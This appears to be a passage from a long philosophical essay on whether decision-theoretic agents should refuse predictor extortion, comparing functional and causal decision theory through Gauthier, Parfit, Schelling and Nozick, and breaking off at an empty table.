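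MacAskill also doubts that FDT applies to most predictors. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and a predictor goes by nationality. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so under FDT the agent should ignore the correlation and take both boxes, even if her predictions are very accurate. This seems to be the right result for extortion. If an extortionist threatens all Scots because most Scots pay, a Scot will be threatened even if he is disposed to refuse, so he does better to pay. The many cases between going by nationality and simulating someone's reasoning are harder. MacAskill argues that the physical facts don't settle whether two processes run the same procedure. He gives the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. Whether it does the same sums depends on what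 its users take the sign to mean. FDT may therefore give no clear answer about whether to pay an extortionist who relies on a personality test and some old emails.

### Would the victim have promised to refuse?

Before the extortionist makes its prediction, even a CDT agent would pay for a device that forced it to refuse. If refusing is worth paying for in advance, it seems odd that it would be a mistake for someone who can do it without the device.

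Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues in this way about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in your account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and once he has paid, you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational, since by morning it would only make you ill. But if you know this at midnight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, and you don't get the money.

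Gauthier imagines that you could have yourself tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. The $1,000,000 would be worth a bad night as well as a day's illness. Surely, he says, it would then be rational simply to decide to drink the toxin, and sleep in your own bed instead.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes binding oneself from deciding. People who bind themselves turn their future selves into automata that carry out the plan. He has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need this ability. But a victim who is bound to refuse doesn't decide to refuse. The value of binding oneself therefore doesn't show that refusing would be a rational decision for someone who is free to pay, even if they think it would have been a good idea to bind themselves earlier.

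Still, Gauthier's argument shows that being unable to keep to a plan without ropes and time locks is a handicap. Someone who could reliably follow a plan once they had adopted it would collect the scholar's money without needing them. But the toxin case differs from extortion in an important way, because the person who drinks the toxin has already received $1,000,000 for being willing to drink it, while the person who refuses after being threatened has received nothing.

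### Do refusers do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more. Suppose the torturer deals with 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. It threatens all the payers, who lose $10 million between them. It threatens nine refusers by mistake, and they lose the equivalent of $9 million, so the refusers do better as a group. But among the people it threatens, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

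Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. CDT agents usually do better on that test. He says he can't prove his test is the right one, and a defender of FDT will object that it ignores how the problem arose, which is what the two sides disagree about.

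Any theory does badly if someone punishes its followers for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. Predictor extortion seems fair in this sense, because the extortionist cares whether people would pay and not why. Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends partly on what is in a box the agent can't influence. If evidential dependence counts, EDT agents will often do best. He suspects that any reading on which FDT agents always do best has been tailored to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no precise definition. Someone could, for example, punish everyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The punishment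 would depend only on behaviour, but the FDT agent would always lose.

Schwarz supports the point with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but the predictor fills the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone who faces the new problem takes both boxes. People who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would take two leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this unfair because it rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz replies that both predictors give a fortune to people with a disposition they like.

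The equivalent for extortion would be a benefactor who gave $1,000,000 to anyone who would give in to the torturer. Whether refusers do better would then depend on whether a person was more likely to meet the torturer or the benefactor. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people judge each other's characters all the time and reward those they can trust, whereas predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare. The reply is stronger for extortion than for Newcomb's problem, since there are plenty of extortionists and no obvious reason for anyone to reward people for being easy to extort. But it makes the advantage of refusing depend on the world the agent lives in, where extortionists with a false alarm rate below one in a thousand may be as rare as the benefactors.

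In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so as an FDT agent he has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and happy. Defenders of FDT reply that the CDT agent benefits from his father having followed a different theory, since he would not have been born if his father had been a CDT agent too. As with extortion, the two sides disagree about what to hold equal when comparing theories.

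### Does it matter that a theory endorses itself?

An FDT agent never wishes that it followed CDT, while a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would change itself if it could. This looks like evidence against CDT. Long before anyone formulated FDT, Derek Parfit considered a similar argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), which compares two views of when an act is rational. On the ordinary self-interest theory, an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for them. On a view that Gauthier held in the 1970s and 1980s, it is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. Gauthier argued that the self-interest theory makes it rational to switch to his view, because people who start with that theory would benefit from switching.

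Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's theory, a rival to the self-interest theory. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. Parfit adds that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acts are rational only when done by someone called Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie, that belief would be useful but still false. In the same way, CDT could be correct even if its followers had good reason to turn themselves into refusers.

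Self-endorsement is also easy. Someone whose only rule is never to change how they make decisions will never want to change that rule. Once the letter has arrived, a CDT agent endorses CDT as firmly as an FDT agent endorses FDT, because becoming a refuser then would cost the CDT agent $999,000. Each agent judges the change using its own theory's way of imagining alternatives, so neither agent's endorsement is independent evidence for its theory.

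Stability matters more to someone who is building an agent. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life would not want it to keep looking for ways to replace its own decision rule. Schwarz accepts that the engineer's question is sensible, but denies that answering it settles what a blackmail victim should do.

### Pride instead of a new theory

Schwarz also thinks the engineer could build a CDT agent that cares about more than money. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, exposing her is rational under CDT, and she has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved the problem this way, since our ancestors probably faced many situations structured like blackmail.

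Refusing is the better act in the running case only if the victim's pride in not submitting is worth more than $999,000 to them, which means that they would rather be tortured than hand over $1,000. An extortionist who knew this could threaten something worse. If not submitting is worth $2,000,000 to the victim, they will pay $1,000 to avoid any harm equivalent to losing more than $2,001,000.

A proud agent also differs from an FDT agent because it refuses however high the false alarm rate is. At a rate of 1%, its policy costs $10,000 in expectation, leaving aside the satisfaction of not giving in. An FDT agent would pay the $1,000 at that rate.

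Defenders of FDT object that giving the victim pride changes the problem instead of solving it, like improving a chess program by redefining what counts as winning. Schwarz replies that changing what the agent cares about is what he intends. He seems right that this is a good way to make agents that extortionists leave alone, and people may already be such agents. But a victim who cares only about the money and the pain still has no reason to refuse.

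### What the debate about nuclear deterrence adds

Philosophers had a similar debate about carrying out threats before they debated refusing them. Kroon recounts in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that some strategists in the 1950s accepted that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but held that seriously threatening one could be entirely rational. Kavka found this paradoxical. There is good reason to intend to retaliate, because doing so may prevent an attack, but no good reason to retaliate once an attack has come. And a rational person can't simply decide to intend something they know it would be irrational to do.

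The philosopher David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier disagreed, arguing in 1984 that someone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires the intention or disposition to retaliate but not the act, since nobody retaliates if deterrence succeeds. He regards any retaliation that results as an unwelcome side effect.

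The same holds for the refuser. Their disposition protects them by influencing the extortionist's forecast, and going through with the torture adds nothing to that protection. A defender of FDT will say that no one can have the disposition without the act, because a good predictor would recognise anyone who planned to give in at the last moment. Parfit can accept this, since his own examples assume that people can't deceive each other. A disposition's value may be a reason to accept the risk that it will lead to a terrible act, but it doesn't make the act rational.

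Parfit tested Gauthier's view with an islander who became disposed to ignore threats in order to escape slavery, and was then threatened with a bomb unless he handed over a coconut. At first Gauthier accepted that the islander should let the bomb go off, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition. Later Gauthier required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring it had made their life go better. Parfit then changed the story. In the new version, ignoring threats once saved the islander's life, so acquiring the disposition was worthwhile even if it now kills him. Rescuers have also just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view he should still choose to die. Parfit asks why a past benefit should matter now. He thinks Gauthier would do better to say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still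 makes one's life go better. By that standard, a refuser who has been threatened should pay.

If someone would drop the disposition as soon as a threat arrived, a predictor would expect them to pay. Parfit accepts that an unqualified disposition to ignore threats may have offered the islander the best prospects, and that any exception might have spoiled its effect. He concludes only that the islander's best disposition has led him into a situation where acting on it is irrational.

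Parfit's other example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is rational too. An FDT agent's refusal is less strange, because the agent can give reasons for it. But those are reasons for having a policy of refusing, and Parfit's question is whether they are also reasons to refuse once the threat has been made.

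### Gauthier's test

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his defence of nuclear deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* he proposes that it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves the agent better off than if they had never made it. In his main example, a farmer's neighbour will help him harvest next week if the farmer sincerely assures the neighbour of help a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida and would lose nothing by breaking his word. On this proposal he should still return the help, because even after doing so he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone.

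Gauthier didn't apply the test to the hitchhiker or to predictor extortion, but it is easy to do so.

| Commitment | If the agent carries it out | If the agent had never made it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the neighbour | A shared harvest, and a week's work | A harvest alone | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Nothing | Yes |
| Pay the driver in the city | A loss of $1,000 | Death in the desert | Yes |
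| Refuse the torturer after a false alarm | A loss of $1,000,000 | A loss of $1,000 | No |

Refusal fails for the reason Gauthier gives for the failure of ordinary threats. In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer without a usable lane, which is worse for him than if he had said nothing and kept it up alone. People have to carry out a threat only when it has failed, unlike an assurance, which they have to honour when it has worked. A disposition to refuse is like a threat because the victim has to act on it only when it has failed to keep the extortionist away. This is an important difference between refusing an extortionist and paying the driver, although an FDT agent does both for the same reason.

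Someone who accepts this test knows that they would pay if threatened, so they can't sincerely intend to refuse, and the extortionist foresees this. With a 0.09% false alarm rate, they lose $1,000, while an FDT agent expects to lose $900. Gauthier once avoided such losses by holding that a person should carry out any commitment that was a good bet when they made it, which is close to the reasoning behind FDT. He gave up this view because someone who carries out a failed threat ignores what they have since learned, which is that the threat made their life worse.

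He does allow that a general policy can justify an act that a single commitment can't. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. We can make a similar calculation for someone who meets many extortionists. Each threat that the policy prevents saves them $1,000, and one refusal leads to torture as bad as losing $1,000,000, so refusing passes the test only if they would otherwise have paid more than 1,000 demands over their life. If the torture were as bad as losing $1 billion, they would have to have paid more than a million. If the extortionist threatened only an embarrassment as bad as losing $5,000, six demands would be enough.

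Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would lose the threatener more than the whole policy of making such threats could ever gain, and he argues that a rational agent can't sincerely make one. For anyone with a normal lifespan, refusing to pay $1,000 to avoid torture is apocalyptic in the same sense. Gauthier mentions that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to people who make them, but he doesn't develop the idea. Under his test as it stands, such a policy would justify refusing when the threatened harm is small, but not when it is anywhere near as bad as torture. This reasoning also treats past benefits as a reason for a present sacrifice, which Parfit objected to in the islander's case.

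### Is the dispute only about words?

Both sides agree that it is better to be a refuser if the false alarm rate is low enough, and that anyone who can bind themselves in time should do so. They also agree that a threatened victim who refuses will suffer far more than one who pays. They may seem to disagree only about whether to call the refusal "rational" or "an irrational act that results from a rational disposition".

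*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly tries to make such choices seem less paradoxical. It suggests treating them as cooperation with one's past self rather than as the output of a new decision theory, and holds that the practical recommendations stay exactly the same.

Separating the questions resolves some of the dispute. The engineer can be right to build a refuser, and Schwarz can be right that the refuser makes a terrible choice when a false alarm comes. But a victim with 24 hours to answer must either pay or not, and agreeing about words doesn't settle which. They can accept all the facts and still wonder whether their earlier wish to be a refuser gives them any reason to refuse now. Describing refusal as cooperation with a past self clarifies that question but doesn't answer it. The past self took a gamble that has already been lost, and refusing now can't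 improve the odds. People who feel bound by promises to the dead may feel bound here too, but someone who feels no such obligation has made no mistake about the facts or the arithmetic.

Parfit would also deny that the dispute is only about words. Gauthier suggested that "rationality" was a technical term in their exchange, and Parfit replied that he was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense. If Gauthier simply defined rational acts as those that come from advantageous dispositions, his view would be trivial.

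### Which earlier standpoint should count?

A victim who wants to follow the policy that looked best earlier still has to decide which earlier time to judge from, and which of the things they now know to ignore. Gauthier concluded that no account of rational choice can guarantee that an agent's acts look best from every point in time.

The choice can decide whether the victim pays. Suppose that before any threat, the victim thinks there is a 99.95% chance that the torturer is a careful predictor that threatens only one refuser in 100,000, and a 0.05% chance that it is a careless one that threatens everyone. Both kinds threaten all payers. The overall false alarm rate is then about 0.051%, so a policy of refusing costs an expected $510, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. The victim therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and then the threat arrives.

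A victim who is sure that they are disposed to refuse should now be 98% confident that the torturer is the careless kind, whom no policy could have deterred, because the careful kind hardly ever threatens refusers. Even an FDT agent would pay if it had known from the start that the torturer was careless. The victim should therefore pay if they may use the threat as evidence about the torturer, but should refuse and be tortured if they must reason as they would have before the threat arrived.

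A natural rule is for victims to set aside only what they learned from events that depended on the forecast of their own behaviour. A victim would then disregard the threat itself but could still consider a newspaper report that the torturer had threatened dozens of other refusers, since the report would have appeared whatever this victim was disposed to do. This is roughly how updateless reasoning works when nobody rewards the agent in one situation for what it would do in another. But the rule requires victims to reason as if they knew about the extortionist and had not yet been threatened, and they may never have been in that position. In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim may first learn of the extortionist from the letter containing the threat.

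Going back to an actual earlier time doesn't help much. The victim may have been raised in a religion they now reject, which taught them never to give in to threats. Going back to before they were born would require probabilities for every kind of world they might have been born into, including worlds full of benefactors who reward people for giving in. There is no agreed way to assign these probabilities, and small differences in them matter. In the example above, if the initial chance of a careless torturer had been 0.1% instead of 0.05%, refusing would have cost $1,010 in expectation, and paying would have been the better policy from the start.

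## How can a threat be told apart from an offer, a warning or a natural danger?

Someone who decides to refuse all threats still has to pay the mortgage. If they don't, the lender will take the house, a serious harm that depends on whether they pay, just as the torture does. A policy of refusing threats therefore needs a test for which demands count as threats.

Defenders of refusal usually ask whether the other party would do the harm if it were certain that the victim would refuse. If it wouldn't, the demand is a threat, and a disposition to refuse can prevent it. If it would, refusing prevents nothing, and the person should choose whichever option is less bad. We call this the certain-refusal test. In the earlier notation, the test is whether a party that never made a mistake would have a false alarm rate of zero or one.

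The torturer in the running case would lose $500 and gain nothing by torturing someone it knew would refuse, so its demand is a threat. A lender would repossess a house even if it were certain that the borrower would never pay, because it can sell the house. When it tells the borrower this, it is giving a warning, which means telling someone about a harm that it would have its own reasons to cause. A shopkeeper who is certain that a customer won't pay keeps the bread and sells it to someone else. He is making an offer, which means proposing something better than the customer would otherwise get. A boulder rolling towards a car is a natural danger. Its path doesn't depend on what the driver is disposed to do, so the driver should swerve.

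Suppose a second torturer is a sadist that gets $800 worth of pleasure from torture that costs it $500. It would torture even someone certain to refuse, because it would come out $300 ahead, but it will stop for a fee of $1,000. By the test, this is an offer, however revolting, and the victim should accept it, because a disposition to refuse would not have kept the sadist away.

### Threats and warnings

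Schelling drew nearly the same line. He defines a threat as a declaration that you will do something you would "manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. If you would want to do it, he suggests calling the declaration a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, and telling him that you will shoot him is a threat. A warning conveys true information and can benefit both sides.

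Schelling's definition depends on what someone would prefer to do after a refusal, whereas the certain-refusal test depends on what they would have done if they had expected the refusal all along. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house where the only thing worth stealing is in a safe, and demands the combination. If the householder refuses, the burglar may prefer to shoot him because he can identify her. On Schelling's definition, she is only giving a warning. But she wouldn't have broken in if she had known that he would refuse, so by the certain-refusal test she is making a threat.

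The time at which one applies the test also matters in the running case. The torturer always carries out its threat, so once it has made the demand it will torture even a certain refuser. Schelling noticed that if someone commits to a threat before announcing it, the announcement is in effect a warning, because the commitment has already changed their incentives. The test must therefore be about what the party would have done before it committed itself. (What follows if it commits before the victim can adopt a policy is a separate problem.)

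*Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick, describes a company that says it will close if its employees vote for a union. If the company would rather stay open and says this only to influence the vote, it is making a threat, but if it would rather close than deal with a union and only wants to inform people, it is giving a warning. The disputed case is a company that really would close but announces this to influence the vote. By the certain-refusal test, this is still a warning, because the company would close if the union won, whatever its reason for speaking. By the same test, a teacher who tries to make a lazy student work by telling him he is going to fail is also giving a warning.

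One person can make both an offer and a threat. Schelling discusses Angelo in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, who intends to execute a prisoner. When the prisoner's sister pleads for his life, Angelo demands sex in return, and when she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother as well. By the certain-refusal test, sparing the brother's life is an offer, since Angelo would have killed him anyway, but the torture is a threat, since Angelo had no other reason to torture him. Schelling remarks that the sister would have been better off if she could have disappeared into the crowd before Angelo made the threat. A trespasser, by contrast, benefits from hearing that the police are coming.

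### Which baseline?

Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, an approach that comes from Nozick's article *Coercion* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every conditional proposal has one part for compliance and one for refusal, and that the test compares the part the recipient likes less with how things would otherwise stand. A robber is making a threat because someone who refuses gets hurt, which is worse than usual. If someone refuses to pay a travel agent for a holiday, they get no holiday, which is normal, so the agent is making an offer.

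Nozick's description of the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events" is ambiguous. In one of his examples, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behavior. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, compares this proposal with two baselines. It is an offer relative to what usually happens, because the slave can now avoid a beating, but a threat relative to what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all.

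Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) describes another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 for a dose starts demanding an unpleasant task as well. We may suppose that morality requires the supplier not to provide the drug at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that is the baseline, and the new demand is a threat.

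The slave owner is making an offer by the certain-refusal test, since he would beat the slave tomorrow whatever he expected the slave to do. The moral baseline has a different purpose. As Kiener explains, theorists of coercion want to know when pressure invalidates someone's consent or excuses what they did. A slave who does something wrong to avoid a beating may well have an excuse. But if he refused every proposal that was a threat by the moral baseline, he would be beaten just as often as before. If the owner added a second daily beating so that he could demand something for stopping it, that demand would be a threat by either standard.

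What usually happens is a better guide to whether refusing will help, but it can also mislead. Zimmerman discusses Harry Frankfurt's point that, by this baseline, a seller threatens customers merely by raising a price. Zimmerman instead asks what the recipient could have had without the other party's interference. Suppose an employer stops anyone from building a boat to leave an island, then offers a destitute islander a job at very low pay. The job is better than destitution, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the islander could otherwise have reached the mainland. The certain-refusal test leads to a similar result if we apply it to the employer's interference with the boats. An employer certain that nobody would take the job would have no reason to keep people on the island.

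The philosopher Hillel Steiner expressed the comparison as a ranking. Let a be how good things are for the recipient if they comply, b how good they are if they refuse, and n how good they would have been without the proposal. The proposal is an offer if a > b = n and a threat if n > a > b. If a > n > b, it is a mixture that he calls a "throffer", such as offering someone a good job and threatening to beat them if they turn it down. In the running case, n is 0, a is −$1,000 and b is −$1,000,000, so the torturer is making a threat. With the sadist, n and b are both −$1,000,000, so the sadist is making an offer. Stevens, in *Coercive Offers*, objects that people can make offers that the recipient would rather decline, in which case b > a.

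The table compares the certain-refusal test with Nozick's two baselines.

| Proposal | Certain-refusal test | What usually happens | What morality requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the torturer or be tortured | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Do a task or get the daily beating | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Pay the sadist to stop its usual torture | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Pay the mortgage or lose the house | Warning | Warning | Warning |
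| Pay a new, higher price for bread | Depends on the seller | Threat | Offer |

### Does decision theory need the concept?

Nesov, in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, doubts that blackmail is a basic concept of decision theory. Blackmail is usually defined as leaving the victim with two options that are both worse than a default in which the blackmailer does nothing. Nesov asks why this default should still matter once the demand has arrived and the default is no longer possible. Without it, however, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, and you would owe thanks to everyone who hadn't blown up your car. He hypothesizes that "blackmail" is what it feels like to have an intuition against cooperating whose reasons you can't inspect. If so, anyone following the advice not to give in to blackmail must rely mostly on intuition to recognize it.

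Nesov is right that the victim's payoffs don't determine whether a demand is a threat. The victims of the running torturer and the sadist both choose between losing $1,000 and losing the equivalent of $1,000,000, but the torturers differ in what they would do to someone they expected to refuse. An FDT agent already accounts for this difference through the false alarm rate, and a CDT agent that has received either demand pays. A decision theory therefore doesn't need a separate concept of a threat, though the word is useful shorthand for a demand aimed at people who would give in.

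In the comments on Nesov's essay, one reader suggests defining the default as what the other party would do if it didn't think you responded to incentives. Suppose a man asks for $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. By this definition, he is blackmailing you if he would have rescued the child for nothing had he thought you didn't respond to incentives, but he is selling a service if he doesn't care about children and would have done nothing. Another reader objects that an agent that doesn't respond to incentives is not well defined. The certain-refusal test avoids this difficulty because it only requires imagining that the person will refuse this particular demand.

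### Prices and habits

Awkwardly, the test counts some ordinary haggling as threats. Suppose the shopkeeper paid $2 for a loaf that is worth $8 to a customer, and asks $5 for it. If he were certain the customer would pay at most $3, he might accept that. His refusal to take less than $5 then benefits him only if the customer gives in, so by the test it is a threat. The customer's refusal to pay more than $3 is a threat for the same reason. If both refused all threats, they might never trade. They need some idea of a fair price, which is a question about bargaining.

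Another reader of Nesov's essay mentions nineteenth-century railway companies that made third-class benches uncomfortable so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. A third-class ticket was still an offer, since a passenger who didn't want one could stay at home. But a company that was certain nobody would pay for a better seat would have had no reason to make the benches worse, so the discomfort was more like a threat.

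Paying someone to give up a habit can turn an offer into a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discuss a case in which Smith watches television, Jones disapproves, and Smith proposes to change his viewing for a fee. The philosopher Michael Gorr calls this coercive because he takes the recipient's preferences as the baseline. The proposal is an offer by the certain-refusal test if Smith would have watched television anyway. But if Smith buys a louder set because he has learned that Jones pays, the extra noise is a threat.

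### Extortionists who change what they want

Suppose the torturer in the running case can pay $2,000 for a drug that will make it enjoy torture. After taking the drug, it will torture even a victim who is certain to refuse. If victims apply the test only to what the torturer wants now, they will conclude that it is making an offer and pay, which would give extortionists a reason to make themselves enjoy torture.

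The usual reply, which a reader of Nesov's essay also gives, is to ask why the sadist exists. If the torturer took the drug only because it expected people to pay a sadist, taking the drug was part of the threat. We should then apply the certain-refusal test to that earlier decision, by asking whether the torturer would have taken the drug if it had been certain of refusal.

This reply is convincing if the torturer forecast the victim's own behaviour before taking the drug. It is less convincing if the torturer was thinking of people in general. Say it expected to meet ten people, of whom m would pay. By the preferences it had at the time, each payer would bring in $1,000 and each refuser would cost $500, so its expected gain from the whole plan was

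1,000m − 500(10 − m) − 2,000 = 1,500m − 7,000.

The drug was worth taking if at least five of the ten would pay. One person's disposition to refuse would have changed the decision only if exactly four of the other nine were going to pay. If eight of the others were going to pay, the torturer would have become a sadist anyway, and the remaining person could not have prevented it, just as they could not stop a boulder.

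Some defenders of refusal hold that a victim should never give in to an agent that made itself dangerous because it expected someone to give in. Refusing has a better expected outcome only if enough of the potential victims reason alike. A victim whose choice is independent of everyone else's would suffer torture without having prevented anything.

To explain why such an agent exists, we must therefore consider every decision, however old, that depended on a forecast of how this victim, or people whose choices are linked to this victim's, would respond. If a torturer gave itself a taste for cruelty a billion years ago because it foresaw that this victim would pay, it is still making a threat. But if it got the taste from a brain injury last week, it is a natural danger, because nobody caused the injury in the hope of payment.

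Evolution can produce something similar without any forecast. Being poisonous doesn't save a frog that has already been eaten, but the trait can spread because predators learn to avoid poisonous frogs. A bird that ate such frogs on principle would be poisoned without changing how the frogs' ancestors evolved.

### Representatives who can't negotiate

An extortionist can also send someone else instead of changing its own preferences. Schelling mentions using thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, since their employer might be unwilling to do the harm, or see no profit in it, once the victim has refused. He also notes that a firm that hands its debts to a collection agency no longer has to listen to debtors' pleas. The representative may have no authority to accept less or to go away.

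A thug who enjoys violence would hurt even someone who was certain to refuse. But the certain-refusal test should apply to the employer who devised the scheme, and who wouldn't have sent the thug if the victim had been certain to refuse. The demand is therefore a threat, even though the thug would gladly carry it out. If the thug works for himself and would have attacked the victim anyway, he is a danger that the victim may sensibly pay to avoid.

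### Punishment under law

Schelling says a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the person threatened. His examples include extortion and most of society's threats to prosecute crimes. A state may spend $50,000 to imprison someone who stole $1,000. Should a person who refuses all threats therefore ignore the law?

The state would usually imprison a thief even if it had been certain that he would steal. One reason is that a thief in prison can't rob houses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who pointed out that imprisonment would still be effective if people didn't regard it as a penalty. The other reason is that punishing one thief deters others. So an individual thief gains nothing by being impossible to deter, and for him the law is a warning.

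The certain-refusal test can give a different answer for a group than for each of its members. If nobody could be deterred, the state would still have a reason to lock up dangerous people, but flogging tax evaders would cost money and bring in no tax. By this test, announcing that evaders will be flogged is a warning to each taxpayer but a threat to taxpayers as a group.

Even so, refusing might be a bad policy for them. Hobbes argued that without a power to enforce contracts, nobody could safely be the first to keep their side of a bargain. People whom no punishment could deter might escape being punished, but they would also lose the security and trade that depend on punishment.

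The mortgage is similar. A lender that had been certain the borrower wouldn't pay would never have made the loan, so it would never have repossessed the house. Repossession therefore looks like a threat if one applies the test to the time before the loan. But a disposition to refuse would have prevented it only by leaving the borrower without a loan, much as a disposition not to pay the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert. Anyone considering a policy of refusal has to count everything that others would do differently because of it, including the benefits they would withhold. A tyrant who flogs people for money is still an extortionist, because he gives them nothing in return that they would lose by refusing.

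### When the victim can't tell

A victim often doesn't know what the other party would have done to someone certain to refuse. If the demand is a threat, being disposed to pay is a mistake that costs the victim $1,000, which a disposition to refuse would have saved. If the other party would do the harm even to someone certain to refuse, refusing is a mistake that costs the victim $999,000 more than paying.

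Suppose some torturers are sadists who torture anyone who doesn't pay, and the rest are extortionists who predict perfectly and threaten only people who would pay. The victim will meet one at random and can't tell which kind it is. For a refuser, meeting a sadist is as bad as a false alarm, so the earlier threshold applies, and refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one torturer in 1,000 is a sadist. If two in 1,000 are sadists, paying is better, and the 998 extortionists profit because the sadists exist.

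If the demand is still $1,000 but the harm is smaller, say an embarrassment as bad as losing $5,000, refusing is the better policy unless more than a fifth of those making such demands would embarrass the victim anyway.

An extortionist therefore has a reason to pose as a sadist when the harm is severe. Schelling notes that someone making a threat might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage to themselves, though he thinks this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. A record of torturing people without demanding anything from them would be better evidence of sadism than words. But torture costs the extortionist in the running case only $500, so one victim's payment would cover two tortures carried out just to build such a record.

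## What if the extortionist commits to its threat first?

The case for refusing assumes that the victim already has a policy and that the extortionist forecasts it before deciding whether to make a threat. But an extortionist could commit first, by arranging to threaten the victim regardless of its forecast and to torture them if they refuse. A victim who knew this would do better to pay, and an extortionist who knew that would have a reason to commit.

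### One game with two equilibria

We can write the running case as a game in which each party chooses once. The victim chooses a policy of paying or refusing, and the extortionist chooses whether to threaten. As before, the extortionist always carries out its threat. Each cell gives the victim's payoff first.

| | Victim's policy is to pay | Victim's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist threatens | −$1,000, +$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$500 |
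| Extortionist doesn't threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither party could do better by changing only its own choice. Leaving aside policies that involve chance, this game has two equilibria. In one, the extortionist threatens and the victim pays. In the other, the extortionist doesn't threaten and the victim's policy is to refuse. The second is an equilibrium because the extortionist would lose $500 by threatening, and the victim would gain nothing by switching to a policy of paying.

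The second equilibrium is fragile. Suppose the extortionist threatens anyway with a small probability, e, that is the same for payers and refusers. Then a policy of paying costs e × $1,000 on average and one of refusing costs e × $1,000,000, so paying is better however small e is. An FDT agent can keep refusing when up to one in 1,000 refusers is threatened only because it assumes that it would be threatened every time if it became a payer.

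The argument for refusal assumes that the extortionist responds to the victim's policy. If the victim responds to the extortionist instead, the extortionist gets $1,000 by threatening and nothing by holding back. Both calculations are correct, and in each the party that chooses first has the advantage.

### Why a threat needs a commitment

If nothing forces the extortionist to carry out its threat, it can choose to torture the victim or walk away after the victim refuses to pay. Torture would cost it $500 and gain it nothing, so it would walk away. A victim who foresees this refuses. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) also show with a formal model that a threat can't extract money if it is costly to carry out and the threatener can't commit to it.

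This reasoning uses subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. Econlib describes it as a way of eliminating unreasonable Nash equilibria. A plan is subgame perfect only if following it would be each party's best choice in every situation the game could reach, including those the plan avoids. A plan in which the victim pays because they fear torture fails if the extortionist would rather walk away than torture a victim who refused.

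If the extortionist has a machine that tortures refusers automatically, it no longer decides at the last step whether to carry out the threat, and a threatened victim does better to pay. The same test now rules out the equilibrium without threats, because refusing would not be the victim's best choice once a threat came. If the victim can commit to refusing, the result reverses again.

| Who commits | What happens |
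|---|---|
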